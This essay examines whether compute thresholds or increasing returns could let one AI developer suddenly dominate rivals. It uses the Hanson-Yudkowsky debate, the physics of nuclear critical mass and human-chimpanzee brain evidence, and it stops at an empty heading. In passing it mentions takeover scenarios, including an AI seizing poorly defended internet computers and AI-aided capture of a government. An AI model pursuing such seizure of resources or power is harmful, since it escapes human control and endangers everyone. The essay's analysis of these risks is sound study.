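# Could thresholds or economies of scale let a larger AI system suddenly dominate?

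## The claim and what it would take to be true

Some people forecast that a single artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company or state behind it, could suddenly become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. One argument for this is based on size. Creating an AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, and the finished model uses more compute each time it works on a task. If capability rose in proportion to compute, a developer with 10% more compute than its nearest rival would have a system about 10% better, which is hardly enough to dominate. People who make the argument from size think that either a system becomes far more capable once compute passes some threshold, or capability grows faster than compute. In both cases, a developer that used only slightly more compute than its rivals could end up with a far more capable system.

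For a larger AI system to suddenly dominate, three things must all be true. Capability must have a threshold or increasing returns to size, one system must pass the threshold before any other does, and its lead must last long enough for someone to use it. If five companies cross a threshold in the same week, for example, none of them gains much on the other four, however much more capable their systems become.

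### Where the idea came from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he could think of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson thought that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that no small team has them all. Yudkowsky replied in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the gulf between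 humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and that a sudden gain in hardware might push a slowly improving AI into runaway improvement. They debated again in 2011, this time over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

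The usual name for this kind of dominance is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology and whatever else matters, large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom argues that a project gains this advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next one, and that faster progress widens the gap. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer "Probably". They add that their wider case for danger does not depend on that answer, since they expect AI that overtakes people slowly to be just as deadly.

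### Returns to scale

Economists use the term returns to scale for the way output changes when a producer multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. Returns are increasing if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The simplest way to write this for an AI system is

capability = size^a

where *a* is the scaling exponent. Doubling the size multiplies capability by 2^a.

| Scaling exponent *a* | Effect of doubling the size | Effect of 10% more size |
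|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (diminishing returns) | 1.4 times | 5% better |
| 1 (constant returns) | 2 times | 10% better |
| 2 (increasing returns) | 4 times | 21% better |

The right-hand column is a problem for anyone who expects sudden dominance. Even an exponent of 2, which would be extraordinary in most industries, turns a 10% advantage in size into only a 21% advantage in capability. A tenfold advantage would require an exponent of about 24, which is so steep that it would amount to a threshold. Ordinary increasing returns can make a much larger system overwhelming, but a slightly larger one would need a threshold or a process that compounds its small advantage.

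The exponent for AI is not yet known. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, considers two cases. In the slow one, each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute. In the fast one, capability grows in proportion to compute (*a* = 1), so it grows exponentially over time because compute does. The paper considers either case, or anything between them, possible. Even the fast case therefore gets its speed from the growth of compute and needs no increasing returns, although the paper notes that fitted curves of performance against compute have shown a faster-than-proportional stretch before flattening out.

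Another problem with the formula is that its exponent depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a test score rises with the square root of a system's size. Squaring the score is a legitimate way to report it, but doing so changes the exponent from 0.5 to 1 without any change in the system. A better test, which doesn't depend on the scoring scale, is whether one system of size 2 does more than two separate systems of size 1 on the same job.

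If the work of the two small systems adds up, they produce 2 and the large one produces 2^a, so the large one wins only when *a* is above 1. But if half of the second system's work repeats the first's, the pair produces 1.5, and a large system with an exponent of 0.7 beats it with 1.6. The pair may also produce more than 2, since two systems may specialise or check each other's mistakes. For some jobs, no number of small systems is enough. Yudkowsky's slogan for this was "4 chimps != 1 human", and in *Hard Takeoff* he contrasts a thousand scientists who read the literature and talk to one another with a single mind that has read all of it and can connect the parts directly. He complained, correctly, that people who believe in the superiority of groups had never compared a hundred humans with one enormous mind, but he had not made that comparison either.

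Arguments about size often confuse three largely unrelated advantages. The most familiar is economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper. If a large data centre pays 20% less per calculation than a small one, its owner gets 25% more calculations for the same money, but each calculation is no more capable. The second advantage is greater capability per unit. This is a stronger claim, that a given calculation achieves more inside a large system than inside a small one, and it is what an exponent above 1 means. The third is more power in a contest. A bidder with $101 beats a bidder with $100 and takes the whole lot, even though their dollars are worth the same. A small lead in AI might bring a very large reward in a market or a war for the same reason, even if the technology has no increasing returns. Evidence that large data centres are cheap to run, or that the best trading program takes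 most of the profit, therefore doesn't show that capability grows faster than size.

### Thresholds

A threshold is a level of some input at which a small further increase brings a large change in the result. It need not involve anything strange at the level of the parts. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, offers the example of boats that improve a little at a time until one of them can reach the next island. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the range of mental work that people can.)

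AI Impacts, a research group, doubts that thresholds of this sort produce sudden winners. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend more to reach that speed, up to the point where the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not, so no gunmaker would suddenly have a far better gun for the same money. The group argues similarly that if adding hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using vast quantities of it by the time their systems were any good. A surprise would therefore require the opportunity for those gains to appear suddenly.

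This seems right for a threshold that people can see coming, but it is much weaker for one they can't, because people don't bid up the price of something they don't know about. Yudkowsky and Soares rely a good deal on this ignorance. They write that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take an entirely different design and a decade of scientific work, and that no one understands intelligence well enough to tell which. That answers the gunmaker argument, but it isn't evidence that the threshold exists.

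### How long the leader is alone

Suppose there is a threshold, and that it lies at some definite amount of training compute, the compute that a developer spends once to create a model. Suppose also that every developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, which is the rate that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs over the past decade. A rival with a fraction *r* of the leader's compute then reaches the threshold after a delay of

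delay in years = ln(1/r) / ln(4)

For a rival 10% smaller, *r* is 0.9 and the delay is 0.076 years, or about 28 days. The delay is six months for a rival half the size and about 20 months for one a tenth of the size. More recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the most capable of their time. At that rate, the delay falls to 24 days for the rival that is 10% smaller and a little over five months for the one half the size.

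The formula does not include how much capability a system gains by crossing the threshold. Whether crossing makes a system twice as capable or a million times as capable, the rival crosses 28 days later, because it is buying compute too. This assumes that both developers use equally good methods and that the rival keeps growing at the old rate. A rival that runs out of money or chips may never cross. If the leader spends its 28 days selling a better product, it gets 28 days of better sales before it has competition again. To dominate, it must do something in that time that will last after the rival crosses too.

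In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed things that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and two of them could make an early lead last. One is cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again. The other is a resource worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it, so that whoever comes first keeps it. Yudkowsky gave an example of the second, an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. The leader might also use its head start to speed up its own research, so that it has moved further ahead by the time a rival crosses the original threshold on schedule.

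Whether a larger AI system could suddenly dominate depends on how steeply capability rises past the threshold. A jump in capability is easily confused with fast continuous growth. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Chess programs made a jump equal to a little over five years of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast continuous growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. The essay reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

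Fast enough growth is as good for the leader as a sudden jump. Suppose again that the leader stays 28 days ahead of its rival, and that both developers' capabilities grow at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 5% more capable than its rival at any moment. If it doubles every four weeks, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, 16 times as capable.

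How many days would be enough is a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo (2019) made the most careful attempt at an answer, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later partly retracted it. He argued that one project could pull ahead even without a sudden jump. Since the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough for domination, so if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. By that estimate, the half-size rival's six months might be long enough, but the 28 days would be far too short.

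In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that his earlier argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public discoveries would speed up every project, the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader that produces only a small part of the world's progress therefore loses its lead in time as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that this counts strongly against any one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff, though he still thought a single corporation that started with about 30% of the relevant research would probably gain one.

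The disagreement about time rests on a disagreement about how much power domination takes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's summary, wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need to become 100 times more productive. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not outproduce the world or defeat a government in war if it can gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, with help from AI. If he is right, a much smaller lead would be enough.

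## Nuclear chain reactions and the bomb

A chain reaction in a lump of uranium has an unusually clear threshold. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, a process called fission, and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape from the lump, or be absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The lump is subcritical and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, while the lump is supercritical and the reaction grows if *k* is above 1.

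Suppose *k* is 0.99. One neutron leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, 0.99² in the one after that, and so on, so the total over all generations is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k) = 100

At *k* = 1.01 the total has no limit. Each generation is 1% larger than the last, and after 1,000 generations the population has grown about 21,000-fold. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the 1940 paper that persuaded the British government to take an atomic bomb seriously, put the length of a generation in pure uranium-235 at less than three billionths of a second. At that rate, 1,000 generations take less than three millionths of a second. A 2% change in *k* turns a reaction that nobody would notice into an explosion, although each fission is the same in both cases.

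Adding uranium raises *k* because neutrons appear throughout the lump but escape only through its surface. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the mass at which the neutrons gained from fission just balance those lost. Frisch and Peierls proposed making the bomb in two pieces, each below the critical mass and harmless while kept a few inches apart, and pushing them together to detonate it. This is an extreme case of increasing returns, because small lumps kept apart will not explode, however many there are.

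Just above the threshold, a bomb's energy grows much faster than its mass. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a 5 kg bomb would release about 500 times as much energy as a 1 kg bomb, a scaling exponent of nearly 4. At around 32 kg, all the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart, so beyond that point energy could grow only in proportion to mass. Their masses were much too small. They put the critical mass at 600 grams, while the modern figure is about 46 kg, according to Cameron Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). But the pattern of a threshold, then increasing returns, then constant returns still holds.

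The largest lump of uranium isn't always the first to reach the threshold. The critical radius is inversely proportional to density, so squeezing uranium to twice its density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. A casing that reflects neutrons back inside also reduces the critical mass. A group with less uranium but a better design can therefore succeed where one with more uranium fails. Exceeding the threshold also doesn't guarantee a large explosion. A bomb that used slow neutrons would have *k* above 1, but it would burst after about a ten-thousandth of a second, having released roughly as much energy as an ordinary high explosive. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the American programme overlooked this problem for two years, until the British pointed it out.

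A threshold as sharp as this can still give plenty of warning, which physicists can use because they know to count neutrons. By the formula above, one neutron leads to 10 in all at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, teaches operators to plot the inverse of this multiplication as they adjust a reactor. The inverse reaches zero at the critical point, so operators can extend the line to predict that point before they reach it. Frisch and Peierls suggested finding the critical mass in the same way, with spheres of gradually increasing size.

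### From neutrons to ideas

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) applied this picture to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. An idea put into such a machine, he wrote, has some effect and then dies away, like a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early reactor) of less than critical size. He thought most human minds are subcritical too, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but in a few people one idea may set off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and he admitted that the passage was one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

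Yudkowsky and Soares use the same physics in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*. They point out that a supercritical reaction needs only slightly more of the same material, not special "superneutrons", and they think minds may work the same way. If so, whichever company found the last missing piece could have an AI that pulled far ahead of the others, as humans pulled ahead of other animals.

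For the analogy to predict anything, some quantity in an AI system has to correspond to *k*. Turing's version, new ideas per idea, is hard to use because nobody knows how to count ideas. A more practical candidate is the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. AI research would sustain its own acceleration once this number passed 1. But it isn't clear why the number should depend on the AI's size. In uranium, *k* rises with size because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface of a larger mass, and no one has identified a similar loss that a larger AI would reduce.

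The length of a generation matters as much as *k*. If each round of improvement takes a month and *k* is 1.01, the flow of improvements grows by about 13% a year and takes almost six years to double. A developer that crosses the threshold 28 days before its rival is then about one round ahead, with a flow 1% larger. If *k* were 2, its flow would be twice as large. The nuclear analogy makes a threshold in AI easier to imagine, but it doesn't provide a value for *k* or for the length of a generation.

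### The bomb as a technology

People often cite the atomic bomb as an example of sudden progress. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Katja Grace, 2015) warns against confusing this with the behaviour of a pile at critical mass. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace attributes this to the large gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in nuclei, with no source of energy in between. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, so chain reactions alone don't explain the jump. Critical mass may have ruled out weak atomic bombs, but scientists discovered fission only in 1938. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful from then until 1945, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the old rate, in each of those years.

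*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (AI Impacts, 2014) estimates that the total jump in explosive power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It finds no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

| Explosive | Approximate cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
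| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

These estimates are rough, and they understate the cost of the older explosives because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb. Cost per ton may also be the wrong measure for a weapon that lets a single aircraft destroy a city. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano instead compared the cost of killing people. He found that the wartime atomic bombs, including development, cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. On that measure, cost-effectiveness did improve greatly, but several years after the jump in explosive power.

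The United States crossed this threshold alone. All five major powers in the war had atomic programmes, but only the American one produced a bomb before the war ended. At its peak, it employed almost one in a thousand people in the country. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, in August 1949, and spying had probably saved it one or two years. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage but a two-year lead would not.

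One reader replied that the United States had had that lead and could not have used it, since it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and only slow bombers to carry them. Others thought the United States did have a decisive advantage but chose not to use it. We can't know who was right, because the Americans never tried. But the small stockpile shows that inventing a weapon first is different from having enough of it to dominate. The same reader thought AI would be different, since software is trivial to copy once it is written. But each running copy still needs hardware.

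### Paying for a jump in advance

AI Impacts argues that gunmakers who see a large gain coming spend most of it in advance. By the same reasoning, we would expect the first atomic bombs to have had similar costs to TNT, as they did. AI Impacts describes the argument as theoretical and its support as uncertain, and treats the bomb as one case in its favour.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a better example of a threshold. Aeroplanes grew faster every year, but their speed was no use for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The jump in the record equalled centuries of progress at the earlier rate. But everyone knew how wide the Atlantic was, a newspaper had offered a large prize for crossing it,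 and many competitors had prepared to try. Because the threshold was visible in advance, the winners had rivals close behind them.

Nobody could predict the bomb's threshold nearly so well. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls, who had thought of using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, estimated it at about a pound. In 1941 a British government committee estimated the cost of a plant for making uranium bombs and the cost of producing each bomb. Ord calculates that the plant estimate was more than 40 times too low and the estimate per bomb about 70 times too low.

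He compares a government's decision to an auction in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. Governments that didn't know how much was enough were reluctant to bid. The United States spent $15 million in its first three years of work on the bomb, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The mere fact that a bomb was possible was therefore one of the most valuable secrets of the war, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it.

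AI Impacts' argument fails here, as it does for any threshold that people can't see. The bomb's high cost is also weak evidence for the argument. The planners expected to spend a small fraction of what they did, so they never meant to spend up to the bomb's full value. If AI has a threshold that developers can't see, one developer might cross it alone, as the United States did. Several might also cross it unintentionally within weeks of one another, if all are adding compute for other reasons.

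Human ability is one threshold that AI developers can see. An AI slightly better than people at a job may be worth far more than one slightly worse, so a small improvement could bring a sudden gain in value even if nothing in nature changes at that point. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that jobs consist of many tasks, so machines overtake different people at different tasks and at different times. This reply is persuasive for work that people and machines can divide between them. It is less persuasive where an employer must choose one or the other, because a machine that can do 95% of such a job replaces nobody until it can do the rest. AI Impacts acknowledges this exception. Even then, every developer is competing with the same humans, so a rival that is a month behind makes the same gain a month later.

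### How often technologies jump

Single cases can't show how common jumps are, so AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The measure has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

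By 2020 they had found ten events that produced large, robust jumps, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain ones. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 1% in a decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere looked at a broader set of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and estimated that about four would show a large, robust jump at some point. One commenter thought that Sempere's estimate might also be too high.

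Many of the jumps were in features that mattered little by themselves. Measures such as the size of a ship or the height of a building averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Its size did not let it dominate shipping. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

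This record is a good reason to doubt that a century of AI progress will arrive overnight. It is less useful for judging whether one developer could get ahead, because the study excludes jumps of less than ten years. The two AI trends it covered, chess and image recognition, had no jumps that large, but both had advances a few years ahead of the trend. A few years of progress matters little in a slow-moving technology, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a one-year lead in compute is a fivefold lead, and a ten-year lead is nearly ten millionfold. The study would not count a developer suddenly moving one year ahead of its rivals as a jump, but that lead is within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo once thought enough for domination.

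## Human brains compared with chimpanzee brains

The best-known evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans have built cities and spacecraft and chimpanzees haven't. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have no special "engineering" module that apes lack. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but an enormous difference in ability emerged quickly by the standards of evolution. If the same can happen with AI, a system three or four times larger than its rivals might be as far ahead of them as humans are of apes.

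That conclusion depends on two claims that researchers dispute: that size is the main difference between the two brains, and that humans dominate because their individual brains are better.

### How the brains differ

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. For years textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, though nobody had counted them. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reviews the first direct count. Researchers using her method turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid full of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count a sample. Four men's brains had 86 billion neurons on average. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives a figure of 28 billion for the chimpanzee, but this is a prediction rather than a count.

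The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that these are compatible with a true average between 73 and 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure but recommends using such estimates cautiously. Across the range from 61 to 99 billion, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times the chimpanzee's predicted number, so the uncertainty about the human figure has little effect on the argument from size.

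Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with ten times as many neurons needs a brain 35 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate with ten times as many needs a brain only 11 times as heavy. At these rates, a 1.5 kg brain would have 93 billion neurons in a primate, which is close to the human count, and 12 billion in a rodent. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that this area holds about 8% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in both humans and other primates.

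The human brain is more unusual in its size relative to the body. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that the relation between brain size and body size shifted when our ancestors separated from other primates, and again when humans and Neanderthals separated from their relatives. The paper criticises an earlier finding that the human brain is only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of our weight, because that calculation included humans among the species used to set the expectation and ignored how closely the species are related.

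Fossil skulls show the stages in between. The volumes below come from Miller and colleagues, and Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron numbers for extinct species from brain size.

| Species | Volume of the braincase | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 458 ml | 27–35 billion (range for this and related species) |
| *Homo erectus* | 969 ml | 62 billion |
| Neanderthals | 1,426 ml | 76–90 billion (range includes *Homo heidelbergensis*) |
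| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 1,478 ml | 86 billion (counted in living people's near contemporaries) |

This growth was gradual. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew mainly within each species over time, and that growth sped up in the more recent species. So if there was a jump in ability, it was not caused by a similar jump in brain size.

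Size alone doesn't bring dominance. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours and has 257 billion neurons. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. That leaves only about 6 billion elsewhere, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues) reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. If this is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans dominate. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) argues that such figures come from sampling too little tissue. It reports 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale,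 where an earlier study using the disputed method had estimated 12.8 billion. Its figure for the pilot whale, around 3 billion, is only a prediction.

Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Under a simple law of increasing returns, where ability grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, both steps would multiply ability by the same factor. Yet gorillas don't dominate baboons as humans dominate gorillas. Either there is a threshold somewhere above the gorilla, or something besides the number of neurons made the difference. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability might grow exponentially with neurons and might have a "thresholding effect", but she has no measurements of either. Neanderthals are evidence that something other than size mattered, since their brains were about as large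 as ours and they died out.

### What Yudkowsky infers from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes a more careful argument than the simple comparison with chimpanzees. He begins by accepting that most of the difference between the species lies in the brain's algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times as large had been enough to turn an ancestral ape into a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

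Yudkowsky then considers how much energy brains use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying a more efficient bulb. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made each extra bit of brain more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently.

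His next piece of evidence is the pace of evolution. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, so the later improvements did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. One could object that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in the later period, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearer a small reproductive advantage *s*, then in a population of *N*

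chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population, which takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Mutations with much smaller benefits would nearly all disappear. So for human brains to have kept improving, each successful change must have given its carrier a substantial advantage. He adds that if returns had diminished sharply, other species would have had time to nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is so far ahead of the others that it has the niche to itself.

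He concludes from this that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware. Evolution got from apes to humans by making the brain about four times larger, not a hundred times. He is much less sure what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms, and says that we can learn very little about this from the fossil record. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

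Yudkowsky thinks an AI might take off from added computing power alone, as a nuclear pile goes critical when someone adds more of the same bricks. Hardware and improvements to software make each other more valuable, so enough of either might push the multiplication factor *k* above 1. But he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. He thinks software has mattered more than hardware both in AI and in human evolution, and because software keeps changing what hardware can do, there is "no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". So although he is the best-known advocate of the argument from chimpanzees, he doesn't treat it as a measurement of the effect of size.

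Even his argument from energy has gaps. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that our ancestors added would use 360, probably more than a great ape can spare on its diet. Cooked food yields more energy and takes far less chewing, and she thinks cooking may have made the later part of this growth possible. If so, brains could have grown because energy became easier to get, without neurons becoming any more useful.

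Our ancestors also competed with one another, so one who was slightly better at persuading allies or spotting cheats might have had many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this could have happened where people competed for the cleverest mate, and that such a large reward for a small advantage is weak evidence about an AI working on a scientific problem. His more modest conclusion, that the returns on additional brain did not collapse as brains grew, still holds. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI must stall just short of human ability, but it doesn't imply that a slightly larger AI would far outperform the others.

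### Abilities that evolution wasn't selecting for

AI Impacts questions whether ability jumped at all. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and it is unclear whether early humans were much better at this than other apes. Humans look so far ahead because of science, industry and large-scale organisation, none of which evolution was selecting for. Similarly, an engineer who spends years making a car quieter will improve its speed only by accident, but the first engineer who tries to make it faster may succeed very quickly. That sudden gain comes from the change of aim, so it isn't evidence that speed has a natural threshold.

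Paul Christiano made the same case at greater length in a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at inventing things or handing down knowledge, so evolution did not make small changes that would have greatly improved those abilities. Once the abilities became useful, evolution made the easy improvements in a relatively short time. AI developers, he argued, have been trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they make such improvements as they go along.

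AI Impacts predicts from this that, with selection for the right things, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain could be much like a human but somewhat less capable. The nearest natural example is *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative whose remains archaeologists found in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, and the cave also contained stone tools that it probably made. Making such tools is far short of doing science, but it is more than chimpanzees do in the wild.

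How likely a similar jump is in AI depends on whether developers are training for the abilities that matter. They can steadily improve whatever they test, such as programming. But if an important ability, perhaps in planning or managing other systems, develops only as a by-product of other training, it could be neglected for years, as important abilities were in apes, and then improve very quickly once someone notices its value.

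### Language and accumulated culture

Another explanation is that humans became dominant as a group. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance mainly to culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. He gives the example of the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spores the local people ate, but they did not prepare it the way the local people did, and it probably poisoned them slowly. Both leaders died in a place where other people, with brains no larger than theirs, had lived for thousands of years using knowledge the explorers lacked.

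Experiments with children support him. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching someone else. A toddler's brain is still developing, so this doesn't show that adults reason no better than apes. But adults have had decades of teaching, so it is hard to learn from testing them what a human brain can do without culture.

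The timing also fits culture better than brain size. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, began farming about 12,000 years ago and industrialised within the last 300 years. Brains did not triple in size before either change. Henrich also thinks culture helps explain why brains grew, since a brain that can store more is more useful when there is more to learn.

Hanson thinks a brain is a large collection of useful parts, each good at a particular kind of task. In his view, human brains are not very different from those of other primates, but the difference lets innovations pass easily from person to person, which was enough for us to outcompete other primates. He expects AI to improve in the same way, so he doubts that one small team could get far ahead.

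Yudkowsky replies that culture and individual ability depend on each other. He argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. This seems right, and it means that the contributions of culture and individual ability can't be neatly separated. Apes may need brains of a certain quality before they can accumulate culture at all, after which culture may account for most of the growth in their power.

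### How large a group needs to be

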